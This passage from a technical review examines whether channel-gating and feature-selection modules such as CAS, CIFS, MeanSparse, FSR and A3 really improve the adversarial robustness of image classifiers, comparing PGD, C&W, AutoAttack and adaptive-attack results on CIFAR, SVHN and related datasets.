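This also explains why the two modules differ. The second module receives features that the first has already scaled for one class, so its gradients are as misleading as those of the final layer. Including it weakened the attack, with PGD-20 accuracy at 47.06% when the attack used both modules and 45.29% when it used only the first.

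It may also explain the high C&W scores. When the network is confident in the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, so the auxiliary terms can determine the direction of the attack even if β is small. The gradient of a margin loss doesn't shrink like this and can outweigh the auxiliary terms. At β = 0.1, accuracy was 61.4% under PGD-20 but 85.5% under C&W. When C&W targeted only the first module, accuracy fell to 44.2%, below the 46.0% of the network without CAS.

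### A second target

When an auxiliary classifier selects the gates, an attacker can also change the network's answer by finding a perturbation that changes the class ranked first at the module, without targeting the final layer. Yan and colleagues tested their own module, CIFS, using only the top-ranked class. When they attacked the module alone, its predictions and the network's final predictions were both 47.24% accurate, so almost every image that fooled the module must have fooled the network as well. Attacking the joint loss did not lower accuracy further.

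With such a design, the network is about as robust as its auxiliary classifier. In CAS, that classifier is a linear layer on adversarially trained features, much like the final layer of a plain ResNet-18, so there is little reason to expect it to resist attacks better than that layer does. A classifier at an earlier block has less useful features and may be less robust.

CAS also lowered accuracy under PGD-100 in the other settings Yan and colleagues tested. At the last epoch, accuracy on SVHN was 45.81% without CAS and 43.75% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was 60.99% without CAS and 59.51% with it. Robust overfitting doesn't explain the deficit, because on CIFAR-10 the deficit was larger at the best epoch than at the last, with accuracy of 49.47% without CAS and 45.69% with it.

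The protocol is harsh but fair, because any perturbation within the limit counts against a network, however the attacker found it. Yan and colleagues used the same β for every image in each test, and choosing the most damaging β for each image could only have lowered accuracy further.

However, they were promoting a rival module, and they tested CAS with two modules, whereas the original PGD-20 results were best with one module after the last block. Bai and colleagues had also attacked the auxiliary classifier by itself. With PGD-20, accuracy was 47.99%, lower than the 48.88% under the joint attack but above the 46.50% of plain training. With Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for networks with unbalanced gradients, accuracy was 46.27% when they attacked the module alone, 49.56% when they attacked the joint loss and 43.35% for plain training. These results support the finding that the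 module is the weaker point, but not that CAS does net harm. Bai and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the re-test.

### AutoAttack results from other groups

Two later papers, *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and one by Gonçalves and colleagues, include CAS as a baseline. Both propose competing modules, so neither is a neutral test of CAS, but both report AutoAttack accuracy. The next table compares results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. Boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

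| Test | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with CAS | Change in clean accuracy | Change in boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, last epoch | 41.90 → 44.74 | +2.52 | −0.32 |
| Bai and colleagues, best epoch | 46.58 → 47.40 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* | 44.11 → 44.23 | +0.76 | +0.64 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28 → 43.40 | −2.59 | −1.71 |
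| Yan and colleagues, last epoch | 44.00 → 42.70 | +2.17 | +3.47 |

Yan and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's component attacks, on 2,000 images, so chance could explain their 1.3-point drop. Even the most favourable result gives little support to the idea that CAS protects correct answers. Bai and colleagues found a robust gain of 2.8 points at the last epoch, but 2.5 of those points came from better clean accuracy. At the best epoch, an attacker could overturn a larger share of correct answers with CAS than without it. CAS does improve clean accuracy, which also rose from 92.75% to 94.56% in training without adversarial examples.

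Gonçalves and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using the official CAS code and its recommended settings. They tested every combination of two networks (ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10), three training methods (standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet). CAS lowered AutoAttack accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 0.7 to 2.1 points, but raised C&W accuracy in 15 of them, so testing with C&W alone would have suggested that CAS usually helps.

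Clean accuracy also fell in all 18, though the other three groups found that it rose on CIFAR-10. The training schedule probably isn't the cause, because *Feature Separation and Recalibration* used the same number of epochs, learning-rate cuts and weight decay. Gonçalves and colleagues may have trained weaker CAS networks for some other reason, which would exaggerate the loss of robustness.

AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of CAS. In its standard form, it uses the final scores, which guided PGD poorly in the re-test, and Bai and colleagues don't say whether they adapted it to the auxiliary classifier. Running its gradient-based attacks on the scores of the first module, in networks with a single module after the last block, would be a stricter test.

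## Does suppressing channels that count against the prediction add robustness?

CAS multiplies each channel by its weight for a single class, so a wrong prediction at the module can change the network's final prediction. CIFS (channel-wise importance-based feature selection) computes non-negative gates from the two highest-ranked classes. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 by about four percentage points at the end of training. The gain was much smaller at the best epoch, and an independent test with the full AutoAttack found no gain.

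### How CIFS computes its gates

Like CAS, CIFS uses an auxiliary classifier to estimate how much each channel supports the prediction. The obvious alternative is the gradient of the final class scores with respect to the channel. But those scores depend on the gates, so training would have to differentiate a gradient, and a network with two modules would need third derivatives. Yan and colleagues avoided this because they expected it to make training less stable.

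The auxiliary classifier A computes one score per class from the channels z. The module selects the k classes with the highest scores, adds these scores up and calculates how fast the sum changes when every value in a channel rises by the same small amount:

g_c = ∂/∂δ_c [ sum over the top k classes i of A_i(z + δ) ], at δ = 0

Here δ_c is the amount added to channel c at all image positions, and g_c is the channel's relevance. If the auxiliary classifier is a linear layer on the channel averages, g_c is the sum of the channel's weights for the k classes. During training, the module replaces the top-ranked class with the true one and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

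A monotone function then turns each relevance into a gate, so a more relevant channel never gets a smaller gate than a less relevant one. Yan gives three options in his thesis:

- Sigmoid: m_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·g_c))
- Softplus: m_c = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(α·g_c))
- Softmax: m_c = exp(g_c/T) / [ sum over all channels j of exp(g_j/T) ]

The experiments used α = 10 for the sigmoid, α = 5 for the softplus and T = 1 for the softmax. At α = 10, the sigmoid is close to an on-off switch. The softplus grows almost in proportion to a positive relevance, and its gates can exceed 1. Softmax gates sum to 1, so with 512 channels they average about 0.002, and later layers need larger weights to compensate.

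We can show the difference by adding a fourth channel, which responds to wheels, and a "truck" class with weights −0.5, −1, 0 and 2 to the three-channel network from the earlier sections. A natural image of a cat has channel averages of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the auxiliary classifier scores "cat" at 3, "dog" at −0.5 and "truck" at −2.5. With k = 2, the module uses "cat" and "dog".

| Channel | "Cat" weight | "Dog" weight | Relevance | Sigmoid gate | Softplus gate | Softmax gate |
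|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

All three functions set the gate for channel 4, which counts against both animals, close to zero. They give channel 2 the highest gate, even though it adds the same amount to "cat" and "dog" and so doesn't help distinguish them. Channels 1 and 3 do help distinguish them, but get lower gates because their weights partly or fully cancel when summed.

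### Why two classes work better than one

Suppose the attack again raises channel 3 from 0.5 to 2.5. The auxiliary classifier now scores "dog" at 1.5 and "cat" at 1. With k = 1, the module would use only the "dog" weights, and the sigmoid would suppress channel 1, the best evidence for "cat". If the final layer has the same weights as the auxiliary classifier, "dog" then leads "cat" by 4.97, compared with 0.5 without the module.

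With k = 2, the gates stay as they were in the table because "cat" and "dog" have only swapped places. "Cat" wins by 1.97 with sigmoid gates and by 0.44 with softmax gates. This result depends on the particular weights in this example, since a photograph of a dog would get the same gates. But with a linear auxiliary classifier, swapping the top two classes never changes the gates, so the attacker can no longer close the channels that support the true class by swapping them.

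Attacks often leave the true class in second place. In a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues found that under PGD-20 the true class ranked first for 46.6% of images, in the top two for 71.7% and in the top three for 81.6%. They cite evidence that the wrongly predicted class usually belongs to the same broad group as the true class, such as animals, and so shares many of its features.

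The next table shows how k affects accuracy, in percent, under PGD-20. In the strongest attack, the attacker chooses the weight on the auxiliary classifiers that lowers accuracy most, as in the re-test of CAS.

| Classes used | Clean | Module's prediction, attack on module | Final prediction, attack on module | Final prediction, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.56 | – | – | 46.62 |
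| 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With two classes, the module's prediction was wrong but the whole network's was right on at least 6% of the test images, so the later layers could still recover the right answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a third class adds too much noise to the relevance estimates.

Using the second class also lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. This may be because, as in the example, the gates favour features that the top two classes share over features that distinguish them. The network trains with the gates in place, so it may learn to compensate, but the drop suggests that it doesn't do so fully.

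### The test of the hypothesis

Yan's group designed CIFS to test the hypothesis that suppressing negatively relevant channels makes a network more robust and that scaling the others by their relevance helps further. Results with sigmoid gates mostly reflect suppression, while softplus and softmax gates add the scaling. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the group measured PGD-20 accuracy of 46.64% without a module, 49.87% with sigmoid gates, 50.38% with softplus gates and 51.23% with softmax gates. On this evidence, suppression alone gives 3.2 of the 4.6 points gained with softmax gates.

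The gates did change the channels as intended. With sigmoid gates, most of the channels ranked from 100 to 512 for "airplane" had average activations less than a twentieth of the largest average. With softmax gates, the network relied on a few channels, and most of the others had final-layer weights near zero and were usually inactive. Robust accuracy also rose for two of the weakest classes, from 16.7% to 22.3% for "cat" and from 25.5% to 28.8% for "deer".

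These results show that the complete module improved last-epoch accuracy under PGD-20. They are weaker evidence for the hypothesis itself, because the network learned different channels once the gates were in place. Nobody tested the plain network with only its 150 over-activated channels suppressed. The ablations also lack a version with auxiliary classifiers but no gates. Bai and colleagues tested such a version of CAS, and it was less robust than plain adversarial training, so the auxiliary classifiers probably aren't the source of the gain here either. The results for the three gate functions differ by at most 1.4 points, with no measure of variation between training runs.

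The position of the modules mattered more than the choice of function. The full design has one module after each of the last two residual blocks. A single module after the last block raised PGD-100 accuracy from 44.7% to 46.0%, while a single module after the second-to-last block raised it only to 44.8%. Using both gave 48.7%, a gain about three times as large as the separate gains combined. Yan and colleagues suggest that the modules refine the features in stages. Repeated runs would show whether the interaction is that strong.

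The weight β on the auxiliary classifiers in training also needed tuning, and the best value was 2. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy fell to 75.2%, presumably because the auxiliary classifiers had learned too little to choose useful channels. At β = 100, clean accuracy was 75.4% and PGD-100 accuracy was 43.1%, lower than without CIFS.

Extra capacity can't explain the gain. The auxiliary classifier after the last block is linear and has about 5,000 weights. The other auxiliary classifier has two layers, and even with 512 hidden units it would add only about 267,000 weights to a network of 11.2 million. Replacing it with a linear layer left PGD-100 accuracy at 49.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 81.5%. CIFS also adds little computation. An epoch of adversarial training took 172 seconds with CIFS and 166 without it, and a PGD-20 test took 56 seconds instead of 53.

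### Better features or less overfitting?

The CIFS paper's main comparison uses the last epoch of training. Yan and colleagues report that CIFS improved the accuracy of both CIFAR-10 networks under every attack they ran. Under C&W, accuracy rose from 45.95% to 50.16% for ResNet-18 and from 48.68% to 53.20% for WRN-28-10. The next table shows accuracy without and with CIFS (softmax gates, two classes) at the last epoch and, from the paper's appendices, at the best epoch.

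| Network and dataset | Clean, last epoch | PGD-20, last epoch | PGD-100, last epoch | PGD-100, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.56 → 83.86 | 46.62 → 51.23 | 44.72 → 48.70 | 49.47 → 49.76 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.29 → 85.56 | 49.17 → 53.74 | 47.08 → 51.51 | 54.17 → 52.03 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.72 → 93.94 | 50.35 → 52.02 | 45.81 → 47.49 | 47.59 → 48.36 |
| ResNet-10, Fashion-MNIST | 85.19 → 83.35 | 66.47 → 66.59 (PGD-40) | 60.99 → 65.50 | 63.36 → 67.21 |

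By the last epoch, robust overfitting had cost the plain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 4.75 points of PGD-100 accuracy. The network with CIFS had lost only 1.06. The gain at the last epoch is therefore the sum of two parts, a difference between the two peaks and a difference between the two declines, in percentage points under PGD-100:

| Network and dataset | Gain at last epoch | From a higher peak | From a smaller decline |
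|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.98 | 0.29 | 3.69 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.43 | −2.14 | 6.57 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 1.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-10, Fashion-MNIST | 4.51 | 3.85 | 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain from CIFS came from less overfitting. At the best epoch, CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.64% to 51.94% on ResNet-18 but lowered it from 55.69% to 54.09% on the larger WRN-28-10. The sigmoid and softplus versions, whose last-epoch results support the hypothesis, were both less robust than the plain network at its best epoch.

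The best epoch is a fairer basis than the last for judging whether gates add robustness. Yan and colleagues consider the last epoch reasonable because networks that train for too long tend to overfit. Resistance to overfitting is useful because it makes the choice of epoch less critical, but saving the network at its best epoch, chosen on held-out images, gives the same protection without any module.

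It is still unclear why CIFS reduces overfitting. ResNet-18's robust accuracy peaked around epoch 75 without CIFS. With CIFS, it peaked around epoch 90 and stayed near that level until training ended at epoch 120. Yan's group suggests that the gates remove redundant channels and so lower the network's capacity, which might also explain why WRN-28-10 had a lower peak with CIFS.

Another possible explanation is that two-class gates add up the scores of two classes and so favour features that classes share. The study of cross-class features described earlier linked robust overfitting to the loss of such features. Comparing the decline between the best and last epochs for one-class and two-class gates would help to separate the explanations, because one-class gates also suppress channels but don't favour shared ones.

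Fashion-MNIST is the exception, with a gain of almost four points at the best epoch. The perturbation limit there was 0.3 of the full pixel range, about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Under PGD-40, which took smaller steps, the best-epoch gain was only 1.4 points. No AutoAttack result is available for this dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference depends on the attack.

The effect of CIFS also depends on the training method. Yan and colleagues found that with friendly adversarial training, which strengthens the perturbations as training proceeds, CIFS raised PGD-100 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.4% to 49.5% for ResNet-18 and from 47.6% to 49.9% for WRN-28-10. With TRADES, CIFS lowered ResNet-18's PGD-100 accuracy from 48.8% to 43.7%. TRADES alone was about as robust as CIFS with standard adversarial training, but the combination was less robust than either.

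The paper doesn't explain the failure with TRADES. One guess is that using the true label in training makes the module's gates for the clean and perturbed images more alike than they will be at test time. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for the two images, and artificially similar gates would make this penalty too easy to reduce.

### Can the gates hinder an attack?

CAS had misdirected PGD attacks because its gates almost never changed in response to small changes to an image. The gates in CIFS almost never change either. A linear auxiliary classifier gives constant relevances until a different pair of classes takes the top two places. A two-layer ReLU classifier also gives constant relevances, except where a hidden unit switches on or off. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* warns that discontinuous masks can hide useful gradients, so its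 module uses a smooth mask.

Even so, CIFS passed the checks that CAS failed. When Yan's group varied the weight on the auxiliary classifiers, CIFS's PGD-20 accuracy stayed between 51.2% and 55.0%, whereas that of CAS ranged from 45.3% to 88.5%. At every setting, 100 steps of PGD lowered CIFS's accuracy more than 20 steps did, as a longer attack should. An attack on the final prediction alone left accuracy at 52.6%, only 1.4 points higher than the strongest attack did. Gradients from the final prediction are evidently still useful to an attacker, perhaps because the gates change less when two classes determine them.

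However, none of these attacks targets the module's specific weakness. To make the module ignore the true class, an attacker has to push that class out of the top two. The attacks on the auxiliary classifiers only increase their cross-entropy, and can succeed by raising a single wrong class. A more suitable loss would reward raising two wrong classes above the true one. In the plain ResNet-18, ordinary PGD-20 already pushed the true class out of the top two for 28% of images, although it isn't designed to do so.

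AutoAttack results suggest that PGD may overestimate the robustness of CIFS. Yan and colleagues tested networks from the last training epoch with the same two AutoAttack components used for CAS.

| Network and dataset | Without CIFS | With CIFS | Gain | Gain under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.00 | 46.20 | 2.20 | 3.98 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 47.20 | 49.75 | 2.55 | 4.43 |
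| ResNet-18, SVHN | 40.60 | 42.10 | 1.50 | 1.68 |

On CIFAR-10, CIFS improves accuracy under AutoAttack by little more than half as much as under PGD-100. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, although testing both networks on the same images makes their difference more precise. There are no best-epoch AutoAttack results to compare. If the plain ResNet-18's accuracy fell between its best and last epochs by even half as much under AutoAttack as under PGD-100, its best epoch would have reached about 46.4%, slightly above the last-epoch result with CIFS.

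*Feature Separation and Recalibration* re-tests CIFS with a one-step attack, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W, as well as AutoAttack. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 46.37% to 48.17%, and the share of images that withstood all four of the first attacks rose from 45.51% to 47.26%. Under AutoAttack, however, accuracy was 44.11% without CIFS and 43.94% with it. AutoAttack therefore found perturbations that the other four attacks had missed for at least 3.3% of images with CIFS and at least 1.4% without it.

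Clean accuracy in the re-test fell from 85.02% to 79.87%. The attack also overturned about five points fewer correct answers, so accuracy under attack stayed about the same. The re-test may have used a poorly tuned version of CIFS, since the original network had 83.86% clean accuracy and the paper that ran the re-test proposes a competing module. That paper also does not state the training epoch, so the lack of a gain under AutoAttack could reflect better stopping, weaker training or the stronger attack.

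## Do later feature-selection methods hold up under strong attacks?

CAS and CIFS rescale whole channels according to their effect on the class scores, and neither has a reliable advantage under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues found that CIFS lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points in the 18 settings where CAS also lowered it. Of three later methods, MeanSparse removes small variations within each channel and needs no retraining, but its gain disappeared under an attack adapted to its threshold. The other two are feature separation and recalibration (FSR), which corrects individual activations that it scores as unreliable, and A3, which rescales whole channels using additional training losses. Both keep part of their gains under AutoAttack, but no one seems to have published an attack aimed at their masks.

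### Two earlier defences

Removing activations can defeat an attack algorithm without making the network robust. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly drops activations from a network that is already trained. For a layer with activations h, it makes r random draws, each of which picks activation j with probability p_j = |h_j| / (sum of all |h|). It then outputs

h_j / q_j if at least one draw picked j, and 0 otherwise, where q_j = 1 − (1 − p_j)ʳ

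Small activations are the most likely to disappear, and dividing by q_j keeps each activation's expected value unchanged.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that stochastic activation pruning (SAP) added no robustness. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) found that this test had omitted the averaging of SAP's output over many random passes. With the averaging included, the same attack produced the intended wrong answer for fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, even after 10,000 steps. Perturbations computed on the network without SAP worked better, with a 70% success rate.

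Dhillon and Carlini therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient as if a similar differentiable function had replaced the operation that makes gradients unreliable. They left the pruning out of the gradient calculation, and the attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%, compared with about 83% on clean images.

The second defence, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), replaces a layer's ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) presents these jumps as an intentional defence against gradient-based attacks and mentions no known smooth approximation that BPDA could use.

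Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-WTA by running PGD for 400 steps with an averaged estimate of the gradient. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes this attack. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, the adaptive evaluation left an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 0.16% robust accuracy. Another k-WTA network had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.4% when the attacker restarted Square Attack 30 times. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate the robustness of a network with thresholded activations, even though one of its four attacks uses no gradients.

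### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, proposed in 2024, also sets a threshold, but around each channel's mean. One pass over the training images gives the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of every channel c. For an activation a in that channel, the operation outputs

μ_c if |a − μ_c| ≤ α · σ_c, and a otherwise

The parameter α controls the width of the flattened band. All activations in a channel share the same mean and threshold, but the operation acts on each activation separately.

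Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a threshold of 0.3. A perturbation that moves an activation from 2.1 to 2.25 has no effect, because both values are within 0.3 of the mean and are replaced by 2. If the perturbation moves it from 2.25 to 2.35, the output jumps from 2 to 2.35, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 0.35. The gradient is zero within the threshold, so PGD can't use it to detect that a slightly larger change would affect the output.

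RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for three networks with MeanSparse, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. It also lists lower results from combining BPDA with APGD, the self-tuning versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
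| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues' WRN-70-16 variant | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Under the adapted attack, all three networks are less robust with MeanSparse than without it, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Each network has the same trained weights with and without MeanSparse, so capacity, robust overfitting and variation between training runs can't explain the difference. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

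RobustBench invites adaptive attacks from outside groups precisely because new defences may be too closely fitted to AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, MeanSparse reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 59.64%, compared with 59.56% for the same network without the method. The adapted attack lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points on CIFAR, so a gain of 0.08 points under AutoAttack alone is no evidence of added robustness.

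A threshold doesn't always hide weaknesses in this way. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) uses soft thresholding, which sets small values to zero and moves all others towards zero by the same amount. With a threshold of 0.3, inputs of 0.25 and 0.35 become 0 and 0.05, so the output doesn't jump at the threshold. The paper reports that robustness remained stable under BPDA, which replaced the threshold with the identity function when calculating gradients. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often weakens attacks because it follows an incorrect gradient, so this result is reassuring but not conclusive.

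### Correcting activations instead of deleting them

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* argues that even activations that an attack has corrupted contain useful information. Its FSR module, placed after the last residual block of ResNet-18, therefore tries to repair them. A small convolutional network, the separation net, gives every activation a score r, and the module turns the score into a mask value between 0 and 1:

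m = sigmoid( (r + g₁ − g₂) / τ ), with τ = 0.1

Here g₁ and g₂ are random noise in training. At test time the module fixes them at the same value, so they cancel. The mask then splits the feature map f into a robust part, m ⊗ f, and a non-robust part, f⁻ = (1 − m) ⊗ f, where ⊗ multiplies matching entries. A second convolutional network, R, computes a correction for the non-robust part, and the module adds everything together:

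output = m ⊗ f + f⁻ + (1 − m) ⊗ R(f⁻)

The first two terms always sum to f, so the output is f + (1 − m) ⊗ R(f⁻). FSR adds a learned correction, mostly where the mask is low, rather than suppressing any activation directly. If an activation is 3 and R(f⁻) is −2, the output is 2.8 when m is 0.9 and 1.2 when m is 0.1.

FSR has to train together with the network because its mask and correction are learned. An auxiliary classifier is trained to predict the true class from the robust part and from the corrected non-robust part, but the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part before correction. This pushes activations that favour the wrong class into the non-robust part.

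The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without and with FSR. The last column comes from Gonçalves and colleagues, who used the official code.

| Training method | Clean, original test | AutoAttack, original test | AutoAttack, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.02 → 81.46 | 44.11 → 46.41 | 44.28 → 45.92 |
| TRADES | 86.31 → 84.49 | 46.81 → 48.45 | 46.98 → 47.50 |
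| MART | 82.73 → 83.28 | 44.27 → 46.55 | 45.88 → 46.16 |

Unlike CAS and CIFS, FSR improved robust accuracy in every row of the same re-test. But its gains were smaller there and almost disappeared with MART, partly because the plain network was stronger.

Some of the original gain probably comes from additional capacity. FSR adds 1.26 million weights to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, an increase of 11%, and the paper reports no plain network of the same size. In its ablations, applying the correction to the whole feature map without separation gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 45.47%, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 2.3 for the full module. A few extra convolutional layers and their training loss therefore produced more than half of the improvement without selecting any features. Using the mask without the correction gave 44.96%, a gain of 0.9 points. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly criticize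 such recalibration layers for differing little in architecture from the rest of the network.

### Does FSR's mask hide gradients?

The random noise in FSR's mask comes from Gumbel-softmax, which makes an on-off choice differentiable. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023, *Supplementary Materials*) compared this soft mask with a hard mask, which is strictly on or off. With the hard mask, the network's accuracy was 47.8% under PGD-100 but 44.3% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the plain network's 44.1%. With the soft mask, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4%.

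However, a function can be differentiable and still have very small gradients. With τ at 0.1, the mask is as steep as the sigmoid gates in CIFS. A score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.993, and at a score of 1 the slope is below 0.001. A gradient-based attacker would learn little about how to change the mask.

The simplified formula suggests that this matters less for FSR than for MeanSparse or k-WTA. The original features f reach the output regardless of the mask, so gradients can still flow through them. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and reached 0% without a perturbation limit. These checks rule out severe gradient masking, but CAS shows that a weakness can remain in a module the attack doesn't target.

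The published evaluations of FSR do not include two simple adaptive attacks. One would compute the gradient without the correction, as Dhillon and Carlini did with the pruning in SAP. The other would add the separation net's scores to the attacker's loss and raise them for activations that favour a wrong class, so that the module leaves those activations uncorrected.

### A3 under PGD and AutoAttack

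A3, the module that rescales marked and unmarked channels by different amounts, is the closest of these methods to an SE block. It averages each channel over the image and passes the averages through a single square matrix, without SE's narrow hidden layer. The same Gumbel-softmax formula then gives one mask value per channel. If s₁ is the sum of the absolute activations in all channels, and s₂ is the sum in the marked channels, A3 computes

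f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

It multiplies marked channels by 1 − f and unmarked channels by f. For example, if s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is 0.67, so marked channels keep a third of their size and unmarked channels keep two thirds.

During training, A3 also amplifies the features, multiplying marked channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. A ranking loss penalises the network if the reduced features of an attacked image predict the true class worse than the amplified features of the clean image. A second loss pulls the scores for the clean and attacked images together and away from the scores for the amplified features. At test time, the network uses only the reduced features.

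For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Gonçalves and colleagues report a large gain under PGD and a smaller one under AutoAttack. They also tested the trained network with the rescaling switched off, which separates the module's effect at test time from its effect on training.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.04 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 44.28 |
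| Trained with A3, rescaling off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 48.87 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, rescaling on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 57.01 | 47.28 |

Switching on the rescaling adds 7 to 8 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, where the total gain is 3.0 points. The other 2.4 points remain when the rescaling is off, so they come from training with the module and its losses. Without the ranking loss, the total AutoAttack gain was 1.1 points.

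The choice of formula for f also affected PGD-20 accuracy more than AutoAttack accuracy. Across eight versions, including linear, quadratic and exponential ones, PGD-20 accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 58.7%, while AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 46.1% to 47.3%. The logarithm was best under both attacks, but most of its advantage was under PGD-20, which misses many adversarial perturbations. With the final version of A3, AutoAttack broke at least 9.7% of test images that had survived PGD-100, compared with at least 3.2% for the plain network.

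Gonçalves and colleagues checked for masked gradients in much the same way as Kim's group. Accuracy fell with more PGD steps and larger perturbations, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. They take the steady gap between the two networks under PGD, about 9.5 points with both PGD-20 and PGD-100, as further evidence that A3 doesn't mask gradients. But the gap shrank to 3.0 points under AutoAttack, so adding steps to PGD didn't make it a suitable attack.

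The A3 paper also doesn't state whether the method removes the random noise from its mask at test time, as FSR does. If the noise remains, an attacker could average gradients over many random masks. An attacker could also use a simple form of BPDA by taking gradients from the network with its rescaling off and testing the perturbations on the full network.

### Results across networks and datasets

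Gonçalves and colleagues tested several other recent methods in the same 18 settings. FPCM (2023) adjusts the high- and low-frequency parts of the features. The related *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) corrects the high-frequency part with a three-layer network and adds the low-frequency part back unchanged. EMFF (2025) estimates the uncertainty of features in several layers and uses the estimates to refine those features. FTA2C (2026) extends FSR by aligning the features of clean and attacked images.

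The next table counts the settings in which each method raised AutoAttack accuracy and averages the change over all 18.

| Method | Settings with a gain | Average change, points | Weights added to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSR | 14 of 18 | +0.2 | 1.26 million |
| FPCM | 12 of 18 | +0.5 | not reported |
| EMFF | 17 of 18 | +1.3 | not reported |
| FTA2C | 11 of 18 | +0.1 | 10.71 million |
| A3 | 18 of 18 | +2.3 | 0.27 million |

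FTA2C almost doubles the size of ResNet-18 but gains almost nothing on average. FSR did best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 23.7% to 22.3% with standard adversarial training and from 24.0% to 22.2% with MART. On Tiny ImageNet, it changed accuracy by −0.7 to +0.5 points. Neither the FSR paper nor the A3 paper reports results on full ImageNet.

EMFF has the strongest record among the methods that Gonçalves and colleagues didn't develop. Its largest gain under AutoAttack was 2.8 points, on CIFAR-100, and it did better than A3 on Tiny ImageNet in two settings with WRN-34-10. A3's results are better overall, but its own developers reported them. Their tables also appear to contain at least one copying error. For RiFT, another competing method, all seven CIFAR-10 results with WRN-34-10 are identical to two decimals under TRADES and MART, which is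 very unlikely for separately trained networks.

The epoch from which results are reported may matter more than any of this. Neither the FSR paper nor the A3 paper states whether its results come from the best epoch or the last. The plain ResNet-18 networks in both papers had about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is between Bai and colleagues' figures of 41.9% at the last epoch and 46.6% at the best. FSR's 46.4% and A3's 47.3% are close to the best-epoch figure, although differences in training make the comparison between papers rough. As with CIFS, the modules may mainly limit robust overfitting.

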